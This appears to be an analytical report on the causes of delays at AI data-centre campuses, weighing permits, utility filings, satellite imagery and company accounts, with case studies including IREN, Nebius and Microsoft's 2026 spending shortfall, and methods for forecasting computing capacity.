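Air permits provide another check because they list the capacity of the backup generators. Developers often install enough to run the whole site, though this is less common at the largest AI campuses. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources with figures from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and it settled on 147 MW. Eight such buildings would need about 1,180 MW, close to the 1.2 GW that Crusoe had planned.

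Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites it lists are in the United States, and many data centers below 100 MW are missing. The database is therefore more useful for checking a large American campus than for measuring delays worldwide.

### Building and air permits

Permit records are the best way to identify a permit delay, because the application, objections and decision usually have public dates. They can also show how many buildings a developer wants and that it plans to generate its own power. But they can't show whether the developer has bought the equipment or still intends to build.

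A developer may also build something different from what its permit allows. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. An estimate of on-site power based only on the permits would have missed more than half of the turbines. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extras. It received permission for 15 permanent turbines in July, and an image from October showed 12.

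### Utility and regulator filings

Utility records are the strongest public evidence of a power delay because they can give both the amount of power and the date. They also help analysts interpret images. The Memphis utility had put the capacity of one Colossus substation at 150 MW, so when a third substation of about the same size appeared, an analyst could infer that it would also supply roughly 150 MW. The utility then confirmed that xAI had asked for another 150 MW, which it expected to deliver in fall 2025.

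Filings with regulators can also contradict a company's guidance. Knuhtsen and colleagues rejected Oracle's target of early 2027 for Project Jupiter because of federal records on the gas pipeline. Companies swear to the accuracy of some of these filings, and a project's opponents have reason to look for mistakes in them.

These records rarely cover chips or financing. They may also not show who asked for a new connection date, but even an approximate date can help establish the order of events. At Nscale's site in Loughton, dates help show whether the grid problem came before Microsoft left. By July 2026, Nscale had reportedly learned that its 90 MW grid connection would not be ready for the planned opening in 2027 (Pratty, 2026, *Nscale's £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays*). News of Microsoft's exit came about three months later.

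That order makes it more likely that the grid contributed to Microsoft's decision, but Microsoft may have decided before either piece of news became public. A dated letter from the network company and the date of Microsoft's notice would show which came first.

### Accounts and earnings calls

Company accounts are most useful for telling whether a company lacked money or chose to wait. They show cash, debt and total spending, but seldom for a single site. Outsiders can't use them to tell late power from late chips unless the company explains which caused the delay.

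Outsiders can check the opening dates companies give on earnings calls against construction progress, as SynMax does. It found that half of the projects originally due in the fourth quarter of 2025 had cleared land by June 2024, about a year and a half ahead. Much of the capacity due in the fourth quarter of 2027 had not made a similarly early start, so SynMax expects many of those dates to slip. SynMax sells this data to investors, who pay for early warnings of delay, but anyone can use free satellite images to check whether land has been cleared.

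### Contracts and equipment orders

A contract disclosed in a share offering shows that a project has a customer, which makes weak demand a less likely cause of delay, but it doesn't show that construction has started. The developer SB Energy told investors that it had 8.8 GW of contracted projects, much of it for OpenAI. Bryant reports that in October 2026 only a fraction of that capacity was under construction and none was operating.

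An equipment order with a deposit is evidence that the buyer had money and a serious plan. The equipment can't run before its delivery date. If that date changes, outsiders need to know whether the supplier or the buyer changed it. A supplier's total order backlog doesn't show this, because it combines orders from many customers.

Nscale was discussing fuel cells with Bloom Energy as a way to power Loughton. A firm order, like other expensive workarounds, would support the grid explanation. Talks are much weaker evidence, because they cost very little and Nscale could hold them without intending to open on time.

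### Nebius in New Jersey

The Nebius campus in New Jersey shows how much images can add to a company's statements. DataOne, the developer, published its targets in March 2025, and Nebius later repeated them. In June, DataOne moved the first delivery from July to August. Knuhtsen and colleagues checked these dates against the chillers visible in images of the roof.

| Period | Promised by then | Supported by installed chillers | Gap |
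|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 25 MW | 0 | 25 MW |
| August 2025 | 25 MW | 0 | 25 MW |
| September 2025 | 50 MW | First 25 MW going in | 25–50 MW |
| October–November 2025 | 50 MW | About 25 MW | 25 MW |
| December 2025 | 100 MW | About 25 MW, with more going in | 75 MW |
| January–February 2026 | 100 MW | About 50 MW (estimate) | 50 MW |

In September a DataOne executive claimed that the full 50 MW building was about to be ready, but images from that month showed enough chillers for only half of it. Nebius repeated the original targets, but this added little support for them because Nebius depended on DataOne for the schedule.

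The chillers were missing, so the second half of the building couldn't have opened even with live power and a full set of servers. Unfinished mechanical work was therefore delaying it, although power or chips might have been late as well.

The images can't show why the chillers were late. The late deliveries the executive blamed account for two months of the four- or five-month delay. Knuhtsen and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to slow installation and testing.

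Chillers are also only a proxy for working capacity. They show that 25 MW of servers could have run in October, but not whether Nebius had installed those servers.

### Core Scientific in Denton

Core Scientific's explanations for its Denton campus in Texas changed as the project went on. Knuhtsen and colleagues traced them through its quarterly reports.

| Results for | Schedule for all CoreWeave sites | Stated reasons for delay |
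|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | First deliveries by mid-2025 | None |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 250 MW by the end of 2025 | Permits, and a redesign for Nvidia's GB200 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | End of 2025 | Weather and construction |

The first two dates don't conflict, since one is for the start of deliveries and the other for 250 MW. The changing reasons may also be honest. Developers need permits before they build, a redesign affects the equipment they install, and storms affect outdoor work, so a project can easily have all of these problems in turn.

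Rain and wind kept contractors from pouring concrete at CoreWeave's Denton site for about 60 days in the summer of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *Summer weather delayed CoreWeave Denton site as company sheds $33B* (Wang, 2025). CoreWeave pushed back completion of the 260 MW cluster by several months. Weather is one of the few explanations outsiders can check, because nearby stations publish daily records, but those records wouldn't show whether the crews were otherwise ready to pour.

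The storms probably explain only part of the delay. Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, so a building would have needed its roof by about 3 August to open by the end of the year. A building that still needed its foundations that summer would probably have missed the date even in dry weather. The earlier permit and design problems may have delayed the concrete work.

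The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025) reports that later design changes caused further problems at sites that several partners were building for CoreWeave. Because different builders had the same problem, it probably came from the customer or the chips. Knuhtsen and colleagues also suspect that a transformer exploded at Denton.

### What Core Scientific's accounts add

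Judging by the accounts, a shortage of money probably didn't cause the delay. Core Scientific states in its *Form 10-Q/A*, an amended report for the third quarter of 2025, that its largest customer for AI data centers, presumably CoreWeave, pays for almost all of the construction. Core Scientific's property and equipment more than doubled in nine months, from $433 million to $954 million, so it was clearly still spending. These totals cover all of its sites, however, so they can't show what happened at Denton.

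The company also reported that tariffs had not materially affected its operations. This is evidence against import costs as a cause of the delay, but not against late deliveries for other reasons.

Core Scientific had to amend the report because the original overstated its property and equipment by about $125 million, or 13% of the corrected figure. The company had kept counting the value of assets it planned to demolish while converting bitcoin-mining sites into AI data centers. An outsider who used the original balance sheet to judge construction progress would have relied on a figure that was too high.

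The amended report also doesn't update Core Scientific's forecasts from October 2025, and the company "specifically disclaims any obligation" to revise them. Investors shouldn't assume that an opening date still holds just because a company hasn't changed it.

### Why companies prefer some explanations

Contracts often excuse delays caused by events outside a company's control, such as a storm or a regulator's decision, but are less likely to excuse poor planning. A company with several problems therefore has a reason to emphasize the ones its contract excuses, as Oracle may have done in its force majeure notice at Project Jupiter. The excuse can still be true, but its financial value to the company makes it weaker evidence of which problem mattered most.

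Investors give companies a different incentive, which is to blame delays on shortages of power or chips. That explanation implies that demand is strong, while admitting to having too few customers may lower a company's share price and drive away its lenders. Wang reports that CoreWeave lost $33 billion in market value around the time the Denton delay became public, though other news may have contributed.

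In July 2025 CoreWeave agreed to buy Core Scientific with its own shares, and Core Scientific's shareholders were due to vote on the deal on 30 October. Bad news about Denton could have lowered the value of both companies before the vote. That gave their managers a reason to play down the delay, but it isn't evidence that they did.

Executives also risk lawsuits and penalties if they mislead investors. US law gives a company some protection for a wrong forecast if it warned of the risks, but no such protection for claiming that a site has power when it doesn't. "The substation is energized" is therefore a more reliable statement than "we expect power by June". The protection for forecasts doesn't apply to initial public offerings, so companies have an extra reason to be careful in a prospectus.

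### Nscale's contract with Anthropic

Nscale's prospectus, filed in September 2026 for a New York listing, shows how a contract can affect both what a company does and what it says. Nscale had signed agreements with Anthropic worth up to $44.6 billion, according to *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026). ITPro's *Reports* describes a six-year deal for 460 MW of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in West Virginia, starting at the end of 2027.

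The contract gives Nscale "only limited relief in the event of supply-chain delays", according to the prospectus, which Bryant quotes. If Nscale misses its delivery dates, Anthropic may be able to end the agreement "without liability". Nscale could therefore lose its customer even if a late shipment of chips or transformers caused the delay.

Even a short delay would be expensive. If Anthropic's payments were spread evenly over six years, each month would be worth about $620 million. Nscale therefore has a strong reason to call any problem brief and to put off announcing a missed date until it has to.

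Anthropic's right to leave would also make its explanation harder to interpret. Suppose the site is three months late and Anthropic no longer needs all of the capacity. It could cite the missed date to end the contract, and the stated reason would be accurate. But the real reason would be weaker demand, because Anthropic would otherwise have waited. Outsiders could check whether Anthropic was still signing contracts for similar capacity elsewhere.

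Financing may also limit the Anthropic project. Nscale disclosed in its prospectus that nobody had yet committed to finance it. At Epoch AI's typical costs, 460 MW would require about $14 billion if the figure is facility power, or $17 billion if it is IT power. Nscale already had $5.5 billion of debt and warned that it would need more capital (Dina, 2026, *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*). These admissions are credible partly because they make the shares less attractive.

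Outsiders can compare some of this with the account of the customer, Anthropic, whose prospectus also describes its commitments to Nscale, according to *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale* (Resvoll, 2026). If the project runs late, a difference between the two companies' later filings could reveal a dispute before either announces it.

### Which evidence to trust most

The list below ranks evidence about why a project is late. Evidence ranks higher if it has a clear date, comes from someone other than the project's owner, or would expose its author to penalties if false. A specific item can still be stronger evidence than a vague one ranked above it.

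1. **A dated regulator or utility filing that gives a reason.** It can establish when a problem began, and others can challenge it. It is strongest if the author wrote it before anyone began arguing about blame.
2. **Satellite and thermal images.** The company can't edit them, and they can disprove a claim about progress. They rank below a good filing because they show the state of a site without explaining it.
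3. **Contract terms and risk disclosures in a prospectus.** The company faces legal liability for them, and they reveal who gains from each explanation. They describe what might go wrong more often than what did.
4. **Firm equipment orders.** A deposit is a costly sign of intent, and a supplier's notice of late delivery can identify a shortage directly. Most orders and notices are private.
5. **Company accounts.** They can make a lack of money more or less likely, but they usually combine many sites and may contain errors.
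6. **Building and air permits.** They are excellent evidence of a permit delay. For other causes they mainly show what the developer once planned.
7. **Earnings calls and press releases.** A named company is accountable for them, but it chooses which problems to mention and often gives several without saying how much each one mattered.
8. **Estimates from firms that sell data.** Their analysts may combine all of the evidence above. Outsiders often can't see the full calculation, and the firm benefits from attention.
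9. **An unattributed press report.** Readers can't judge what the source saw or stood to gain. Such a report can still be the first to give a useful detail, such as the 60 lost days at Denton, which then needs confirmation from daily site records or dated images.

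## What explains Microsoft's spending shortfall in autumn 2026?

Microsoft spent about $5 billion less than planned in the third quarter of 2026, most likely because outside companies were late to deliver computing capacity it had agreed to rent. The best-documented case is IREN, a former bitcoin miner whose Texas campus was unfinished, though Microsoft may have contributed to that delay. Two other suppliers had different problems.

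### Which $5 billion

News reports differ on what fell by $5 billion, but both versions are correct and cover largely the same money. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Microsoft's spending in the quarter that ended on 30 September was $5 billion below its forecast for that quarter. ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026) reported a $5 billion cut in the forecast for the year.

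In the July earnings call, Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, forecast capital spending of "over $50 billion" for the September quarter and about $175 billion for calendar 2026, according to the transcript published by Microsoft (2026). In October she reported $45.2 billion for the quarter. She also lowered her forecast for the calendar year to about $170 billion, according to Yicai's *微软最新财报出炉* (2026).

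| Period | July forecast | October figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| September quarter | Over $50 billion | $45.2 billion (actual) | At least $4.8 billion |
| Calendar 2026 | About $175 billion | About $170 billion (forecast) | About $5 billion |

Microsoft lowered its annual forecast, which it would not have needed to do if it had expected to catch up by December. In July, subtracting the $41 billion spent in the June quarter and the $50 billion forecast for the September quarter left $84 billion for the March and December quarters combined. In October, subtracting $41 billion and $45.2 billion from the new forecast left $83.8 billion. Spending for the March quarter was already fixed, so the plan for the December quarter had hardly changed, and the missing spending had moved out of 2026. The forecasts are round numbers, so they could hide a shift of a billion dollars or two.

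Hood's explanation fits this. She said some deliveries had slipped to the second half, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Microsoft's financial year starts in July, so its second half runs from January to June 2027.

An accounting change can make the cut look much larger. In April, Microsoft forecast about $190 billion in capital spending for calendar 2026, according to alpha6688's *美股財報* (2026). That was $20 billion more than its October forecast. About $15 billion of the difference arose in July, when Microsoft extended the estimated life of its data centers from 15 to 25 years. More of its future leases therefore count as operating leases, which it excludes from capital spending. The forecast of over $50 billion already allowed for this change.

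格隆汇 reports that Microsoft's cash spending of $39.4 billion was 14.3%, or about $6.6 billion, below what analysts expected. That gap measures the error in the analysts' forecasts, not a change in Microsoft's plans.

### The evidence in date order

Most of the evidence about the cause appeared within ten days of Microsoft's results.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Original source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July | Microsoft forecasts over $50 billion for the September quarter | Microsoft's earnings call |
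| August | IREN delivers the first of four buildings for Microsoft | IREN |
| 27 August | IREN aims to have $4 billion of annual revenue running by 31 December | IREN's annual results |
| September | DataOne, which builds for Nebius, receives a $1 million fine over its generators | Regulators |
| October | Microsoft leaves Nscale's Loughton project | Press reports |
| 21 October | IREN's fourth building has no cooling or backup generators | Satellite image, published by Business Insider in November |
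| 28 October | Microsoft reports the shortfall | Microsoft's earnings call |
| 4 November | The Information links the shortfall to IREN | Unnamed sources |
| 5 November | Bloomberg describes Microsoft's review of neocloud projects | Unnamed sources |
| 5 November | IREN moves its revenue target to early 2027 | IREN's quarterly results |
| 6 November | CNBC reports that Microsoft asked IREN for a networking upgrade | Unnamed sources |

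On the October call, Hood said that "some third-party capacity deliveries we expected in Q1 were delayed", according to Moadel's *IREN Sinks 9% After Report Links It to Microsoft's AI Spending Delay* (2026). 信報's *AI丨因雲商Iren計劃延期 微軟據報削減數據中心支出* reports that this was the third call on which she had raised such delays. She did not name a supplier.

"Capacity" from an outside provider can mean a building, its power supply and its servers together, so her statement does not identify the cause. Summaries can accidentally make the statement seem more specific. For example, *微软财报会实录* (2026), from the Chinese news service 财联社, lists GPU delivery delays among Microsoft's short-term problems, which a reader could easily take to mean a chip shortage.

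Microsoft's spending makes a general chip shortage unlikely. In the June quarter, about two-thirds of its capital spending, or roughly $27 billion, went to short-lived equipment, mainly processors. In the September quarter, the share was about three-quarters, or roughly $34 billion. Higher component prices account for some of the increase, but Microsoft was evidently still receiving large numbers of chips.

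### The suppliers

IREN has a five-year, $9.7 billion contract to lease GPU servers to Microsoft in Childress, Texas. It is putting them in four 50 MW buildings, called Horizon 1 to 4. ServerNews reports that IREN had already blamed a delay to Horizon 1 on a shortage of equipment, a term that could refer to building equipment or servers.

IREN's contract is large enough to explain much of the shortfall. If its $9.7 billion value were split evenly, each building would account for about $2.4 billion, and two late ones for $4.85 billion. This estimate is rough because the contract covers five years of payments, and Microsoft may not record all of them as capital spending when a building is handed over. It is also unclear how many of the remaining buildings Microsoft expected by the end of September. Moadel notes that IREN's share of the gap is unknown.

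Nebius is a second candidate. Its $17.4 billion deal with Microsoft depends on the New Jersey campus where DataOne missed its 2025 dates. The data firm Aterio, which analysed the suppliers' sites for Business Insider, estimated that about 140 MW there might be delayed until 2027. Aterio said DataOne had trouble getting permits for the generators it first chose, then faced further delays getting approval to switch to fuel cells. The $1 million fine was for running generators without the required permits.

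Nscale's site at Loughton, in Britain, was not due to open until 2027, so its late grid connection cannot explain the September shortfall. The delay is relevant to what Microsoft did afterwards.

### IREN and Microsoft blame each other

IREN's results partly contradict Hood's account. IREN moved its revenue target from the end of 2026 to January 2027, or possibly the end of February. It blamed a customer's design revision and supplier scheduling, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). IREN did not name the customer, but CNBC reported that Microsoft had asked for upgraded networking equipment, which delayed the start of service for some of IREN's capacity to January or February.

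Each company has a reason to prefer its own version. IREN wants lenders and other customers to see it as a reliable builder, and Microsoft wants investors to know that it still has plenty of demand. Both versions can be true, since a supplier can be late on a building and the tenant can then change the design.

The image of Horizon 4 suggests that IREN was late for reasons of its own. On 21 October, the building had neither cooling nor backup power, which it would need whichever networking equipment it used. EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026) also mentions concern about wiring at the unfinished site.

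The missing equipment may still have an innocent explanation. If Microsoft asked for the upgrade in the summer and the new parts couldn't arrive before January, IREN had little reason to hurry the cooling, and the delay would count as pacing. But IREN was already behind by October, so if the request came then, the upgrade may not have added any delay. None of the reports gives the date of the request.

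The change of target also concerns more than Microsoft, because some of the growth needed to reach $4 billion a year depends on other customers and buildings. Spread over five years, the Microsoft contract is worth about $1.9 billion a year, less than half of the target. IREN's AI cloud revenue was $200 million in the September quarter, an annual rate of $800 million, so it had to grow fivefold to reach the target.

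IREN's finances may be another cause. According to 信報, The Information reported that rising loan costs had put the company under pressure. IREN described the revenue target as contracted and funded. These statements don't conflict, because a company can have the money to finish a project and still pay more than expected. There is no report that IREN stopped work because it couldn't pay.

A power shortage is less likely. IREN mined bitcoin at Childress before it turned to AI, so the site already had a large electricity supply.

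### Did Microsoft choose to spend less?

Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results suggest that it wanted more capacity. Revenue at Azure, its cloud business, rose 48% from a year earlier, compared with 43% in the previous quarter. Hood said customers still wanted more than Microsoft could supply, and she forecast over $50 billion of capital spending for the December quarter.

New commercial orders fell 12%, which 格隆汇 attributes to an unusually large Azure order a year earlier. The total value of signed contracts was flat at $677 billion, compared with $678 billion in June. But those contracts are worth almost two years of Microsoft's total revenue, so one quarter without growth is a poor reason to postpone servers that customers would use immediately.

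Hood said in July that if demand weakened, Microsoft would slow its purchases of processors, which are its largest cost and have short lead times, and could change the timing of many buildings. But its spending on short-lived equipment rose in the September quarter.

Microsoft's own choices played a larger part in what followed. Bloomberg reported that some senior Microsoft executives felt "buyer's remorse" about neocloud deals after delays, regulatory obstacles and high costs. Microsoft was reviewing projects linked to IREN, Nebius and Nscale, dropping some it considered risky and debating whether to sign new contracts. According to CNBC, Microsoft had not decided which suppliers to stop using. Reuters reported that Microsoft had also passed up an option on another 700 MW at Nscale's Texas site but kept its existing agreement there.

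The reported reasons for the shortfall are mostly problems with the suppliers, and Azure's growth supports that explanation. Weaker demand is also a possible motive, since Microsoft left leases in 2025 when it apparently had more capacity than it needed. A Microsoft spokesperson said only that large infrastructure plans change as circumstances do.

### Updating by likelihood ratios

With several causes and several pieces of imperfect evidence, it helps to write down how far each piece should change one's mind. The likelihood of a piece of evidence is the chance of seeing it if a particular cause is the true one. Dividing the likelihood under one cause by the likelihood under another gives the likelihood ratio:

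new odds of A against B = old odds × (chance of the evidence if A) ÷ (chance of the evidence if B)

Suppose construction trouble is initially twice as likely as a chip shortage, and an image then shows an unfinished building. If such an image is eight times as likely under construction trouble as under a chip shortage, the odds favoring construction trouble rise from 2:1 to 16:1. Even striking evidence leaves the odds unchanged if it is equally likely under both causes.

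With more than two causes, it is easier to multiply each starting percentage by its likelihood and then rescale the results to total 100%. The following numbers are illustrative judgements, not measurements, for a late site resembling Childress.

The analyst starts with a 30% chance that power is the cause, 10% for chips, 20% for money or choice and 40% for construction, including permits. An unfinished building has a likelihood of 0.2 under power, 0.1 under chips, 0.4 under money or choice and 0.8 under construction. It is unlikely under chips because an owner short of servers usually lets the builders finish. Multiplying gives:

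- Power: 30 × 0.2 = 6
- Chips: 10 × 0.1 = 1
- Money or choice: 20 × 0.4 = 8
- Construction: 40 × 0.8 = 32

The total is 47, so the chance of a construction cause is now 32 ÷ 47, or 68%.

The tenant also keeps leasing capacity elsewhere, which it would probably do if this site lacked power or was hard to build, but not if it had decided to wait. Finally, the supplier is reportedly paying a lot to borrow. Such a report is three times as likely if the delay was caused by financing trouble or a decision to wait as it would be if the cause were something else.

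| Evidence | Likelihoods (power, chips, money or choice, construction) | Power | Chips | Money or choice | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 30% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Unfinished building | 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 | 13% | 2% | 17% | 68% |
| Tenant still leases elsewhere | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 15% | 1% | 3% | 80% |
| Supplier's loans are costly | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 14% | 1% | 9% | 75% |

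The loan report triples the odds that money or choice, rather than construction, explains the shortfall, but construction is still much more likely because the earlier evidence favoured it so strongly.

### How much the answer depends on the inputs

Together, the three pieces of evidence favour the four explanations in the ratio 4 (power) to 1 (chips) to 4 (money or choice) to 16 (construction). Readers who start with different percentages can apply the same ratio to them.

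| Starting point (power, chips, money or choice, construction) | Power | Chips | Money or choice | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 10, 20, 40 | 14% | 1% | 9% | 75% |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 16% | 4% | 16% | 64% |
| 60, 10, 10, 20 | 39% | 2% | 7% | 52% |
| 20, 10, 50, 20 | 13% | 2% | 33% | 52% |

Construction remains the most likely cause unless the analyst initially considered power, or money or choice, more than four times as likely as construction. The analyst's initial view affects confidence in this conclusion much more than it affects the ranking. An analyst who expected a power shortage, for example, ends up giving construction a 52% probability.

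The evidence about the tenant's other leases is the least reliable. Microsoft agreed to take the Abilene expansion in March 2026, but by November it was leaving some projects and reconsidering others. If the analyst drops this evidence as too mixed, the estimate for money or choice rises from 9% to 38%, and the estimate for construction falls to 51%.

Money and choice should also be separated, because the evidence bears on them differently. A tenant that keeps leasing elsewhere probably hasn't lost interest, but its leasing doesn't show whether the supplier can pay its builders. Suppose the analyst splits the group's 20% evenly and gives a supplier's financing trouble a likelihood of 0.6 for this evidence, the same as power. If the other likelihoods stay the same, financing trouble ends at 23%, choice at 4% and construction at 61%. The supplier's finances therefore deserve more attention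 than the 9% for the combined group suggests.

### Reports that share a source

Multiplying likelihoods is valid only if each piece of evidence adds something the others don't. Articles about Microsoft's shortfall often just repeat earlier reporting. Moadel and 信報 both relay The Information's account of IREN, ServerNews summarizes Business Insider, and EconoTimes combines Bloomberg and CNBC. Ten articles may rest on four or five original reports, and some of those may rely on the same unnamed sources.

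Counting the same report more than once adds no new information, but it can change which explanation looks most likely. In the illustrative case, an analyst who reads the loan report in two newspapers and counts it twice raises the probability that money or choice is the cause from 9% to 24%. Counting it three times raises that probability to 48%, ahead of construction at 43%.

IREN's later revenue target results partly from the unfinished buildings, so it adds little to the image of Horizon 4. Costly loans may also result from a late building, because lenders charge more when a project falls behind. If so, the loan report is weaker evidence of a financing cause than a ratio of three to one implies.

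The satellite image and IREN's statement about the design revision come from separate sources, so each should count fully as evidence. They support different explanations, which makes it harder to settle on one cause at Childress.

### The cause at each level

| Level | Most likely cause | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Childress | Unfinished construction, with a customer's design change as a possible second cause | Which came first |
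| Nebius in New Jersey | Permits for on-site power | The 140 MW is an outsider's estimate |
| Loughton | Late grid connection, followed by Microsoft's decision to leave | When Microsoft decided |
| Microsoft's September quarter | Late suppliers | How much each one contributed |
| Microsoft's later withdrawals | Choice, largely in response to the delays | Whether its own need for capacity had also changed |

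A tenant's spending can therefore fall because a supplier is late with construction or has trouble with financing or, as at Loughton, because a grid connection in another country is slow. In each case, the tenant's accounts show the same shortfall against planned spending. If the tenant then tires of waiting and withdraws, that is its own choice, even though a builder or a utility caused the original delay.

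Microsoft's withdrawal can also harm suppliers that were not late. Shares in IREN and Nebius each fell about 20% on 5 November, according to EconoTimes. CNBC reported that neoclouds already faced high borrowing costs and heavy debts, so losing Microsoft could leave even an on-schedule site short of financing. Nscale faces the same risk after Loughton.

The $4.8 billion shortfall is also small compared with Microsoft's recent expansion. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for about 126 MW, and Microsoft said in July that it had added about 1 GW in the previous quarter.

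### What would settle it

The most useful document would be the change order, or similar agreement, in which Microsoft asked IREN for the new networking equipment, because it should show when Microsoft made the request and which delivery dates applied then. If Horizons 2 to 4 were already behind those dates, IREN's construction caused the first part of the delay, but if they were on schedule, Microsoft's request caused it.

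Microsoft's public accounts combine all of its leases, so they can't be used to divide the $4.8 billion among suppliers such as IREN and Nebius. That would require Microsoft's internal delivery schedule, with the amount it planned to record for each site.

Outsiders can partly test what is causing the delay at Childress without either document. If images from January 2027 show that Horizon 4 has its cooling and generators in place but has not opened, the networking upgrade becomes a more likely cause of the remaining delay. If the cooling is still missing, unfinished construction is delaying the opening.

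## How should the cause of a delay change a forecast of computing capacity?

Suppose four 1 GW campuses each announce a six-month delay. One lost its chips to another buyer, one is waiting for its region's grid, one has an owner who decided to wait, and one has a late cooling system. A forecaster who simply adds six months to all four opening dates will probably be right only about the campus with the late cooling system.

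### What each cause changes

When one campus can't get chips, another buyer usually has them. If that buyer has enough power to run them, world computing capacity hardly changes, so the forecaster should push back the campus's date but keep the world total unchanged. The same applies to electrical equipment. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that when a customer cancels an order, the manufacturer gives that customer's place in the queue to the next buyer.

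A regional grid limit affects many sites at once, including some whose owners haven't announced a delay yet, so the forecaster should review every project in the region.

A deferral can end quickly or turn into a cancellation. The Abilene expansion that OpenAI declined had a new tenant within weeks, while the Microsoft and G42 project in Kenya stalled and may shrink. A forecast should therefore weight a deferred project's capacity by its chance of opening, not just move its opening date. If a 1 GW campus has a 60% chance of opening six months late and a 40% chance of never opening, it should count as 0.6 GW from the new date onward.

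A construction problem mostly costs months. The owner has already spent much of the money and has every reason to finish.

| Cause | Opening date | Chance that the site ever opens | World capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips went to another buyer | Later, until the owner gets a new allocation | Little changed | Almost unchanged |
| Regional grid limit | Later, together with nearby sites | Somewhat lower | Lower by the total of all affected sites |
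| Financing limit | Unclear until a lender or buyer appears | Lower, unless the site attracts a richer owner | Lower if nobody takes over |
| Deferral | Soon after a restart, or years later | Lower | Depends on whether the owner builds elsewhere |
| Construction problem | A few months later | Little changed | Lower for a few months |

The last column assumes that powered buildings are scarcer than chips. If chips are scarcer, even a construction problem reduces the world's computing capacity only slightly, because the owner can send the chips to another building.

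### Learning from similar projects

Reference-class forecasting means predicting a project's outcome from the record of similar projects instead of from its own plan. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, forecasts demand from large customers this way. In *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*, Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025), three of its executives, compared customers' plans with what happened:

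- New large customers due between 2022 and 2024 started about 220 days late on average.
- Data centers due in those years drew 49.8% of the power they had requested.
- Some projects had only a letter from a utility officer vouching for them. Of the load from such projects due in 2024, 55.4% was in service by February 2025.

ERCOT turned these results into discounts. In ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025), a 100 MW data center with only an officer's letter counts as:

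100 MW × 55.4% × 49.8% = 27.6 MW

That figure works for planning power lines but is too low for a forecast of computing capacity, because a completed data center can use much less power than it reserved. Epoch AI puts average use at 60% to 80% of capacity. The 55.4% alone is a better guide to how much gets built, although it counts a project that was a few months late in early 2025 as a failure.

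The right discount also depends on the consequences of being wrong. For its 2025 transmission plan, ERCOT counted projects with signed contracts in full and assumed no delay. For its own budget, which would fall short if it overestimated electricity sales, it assumed a delay of 365 days and counted only 20% of the energy from projects backed by letters from company officers. Utility Dive reports that ERCOT's main adjusted forecast cut expected Texas demand in 2030 from 208 GW to 138 GW, and that the firm Ascend estimates 120 GW.

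A reference class is useful only if the new projects resemble the old ones. The customers due between 2022 and 2024 included few campuses as large as those planned now, and the pipeline has since filled with speculative requests. By May 2026, utilities' forecast for 2032 had reached 367,790 MW, more than four times the state's record demand. In its *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026), ERCOT offered regulators two corrections, one applying the past success rate of large computing sites and the other counting only projects that qualified for a one-time study called Batch Zero.

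ERCOT preferred Batch Zero, whose rules can require site control, financial security, a confirmed customer, signed building contracts and orders for equipment with long lead times, depending on the project. The rules therefore cover a project's customer and finances, which SemiAnalysis's milestone test leaves out. A forecaster can combine the two corrections by grouping projects by milestone and then applying each group's past success rate.

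### Opening and cancellation compete

A pending project can end by opening or by cancellation, and either one rules out the other. Statisticians call such outcomes competing risks. If both rates stay constant, the share of projects that ever open is:

share that opens = opening rate ÷ (opening rate + cancellation rate)

If 10% of pending projects open each quarter and developers cancel another 5%, two-thirds will eventually open. After two years, 49% of the original projects will be open, 24% cancelled and 27% still pending.

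A common mistake is to drop cancelled projects from the data and measure only how fast the others open. If 10% of the unopened projects open each quarter, this method predicts that 57% will open within two years and that all will open eventually.

How a delay affects the opening and cancellation rates depends on its cause. A shortage of electricians might lower the opening rate to 8% and leave the cancellation rate at 5%, in which case 62% of projects would still open. A wave of deferrals might lower the opening rate to 5% and raise the cancellation rate to 10%, in which case only a third would open, though early on both groups would look late.

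### Adding up the projects

A project-by-project forecast has four steps.

1. Sort the projects by the milestones they have passed.
2. Give each group a chance of ever opening, based on past projects at the same stage.
3. Give each group a spread of opening dates, also from past projects, and adjust it for any delay whose cause is known.
4. Multiply the capacity by both chances and add up the results.

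The chances in this example are illustrative.

| Stage | Announced | Ever opens | Of those, open by the target date | Of those, open a year later | Expected by the target date | Expected a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished building, live power | 4 GW | 95% | 90% | 100% | 3.42 GW | 3.80 GW |
| Under construction | 6 GW | 90% | 60% | 90% | 3.24 GW | 4.86 GW |
| Land, power and permits only | 5 GW | 60% | 10% | 50% | 0.30 GW | 1.50 GW |
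| Announced only | 10 GW | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0 GW | 0.10 GW |
| Total | 25 GW | | | | 6.96 GW | 10.26 GW |

Developers have announced 25 GW for the target date, but the forecast is about 7 GW, nearly all of it from sites where building has started.

Suppose 2 GW of the capacity under construction is late. If the cause is a construction problem, the forecaster might lower the chance of meeting the target date from 60% to 20%. The forecast for that date falls by 0.72 GW, but the forecast for a year later doesn't change.

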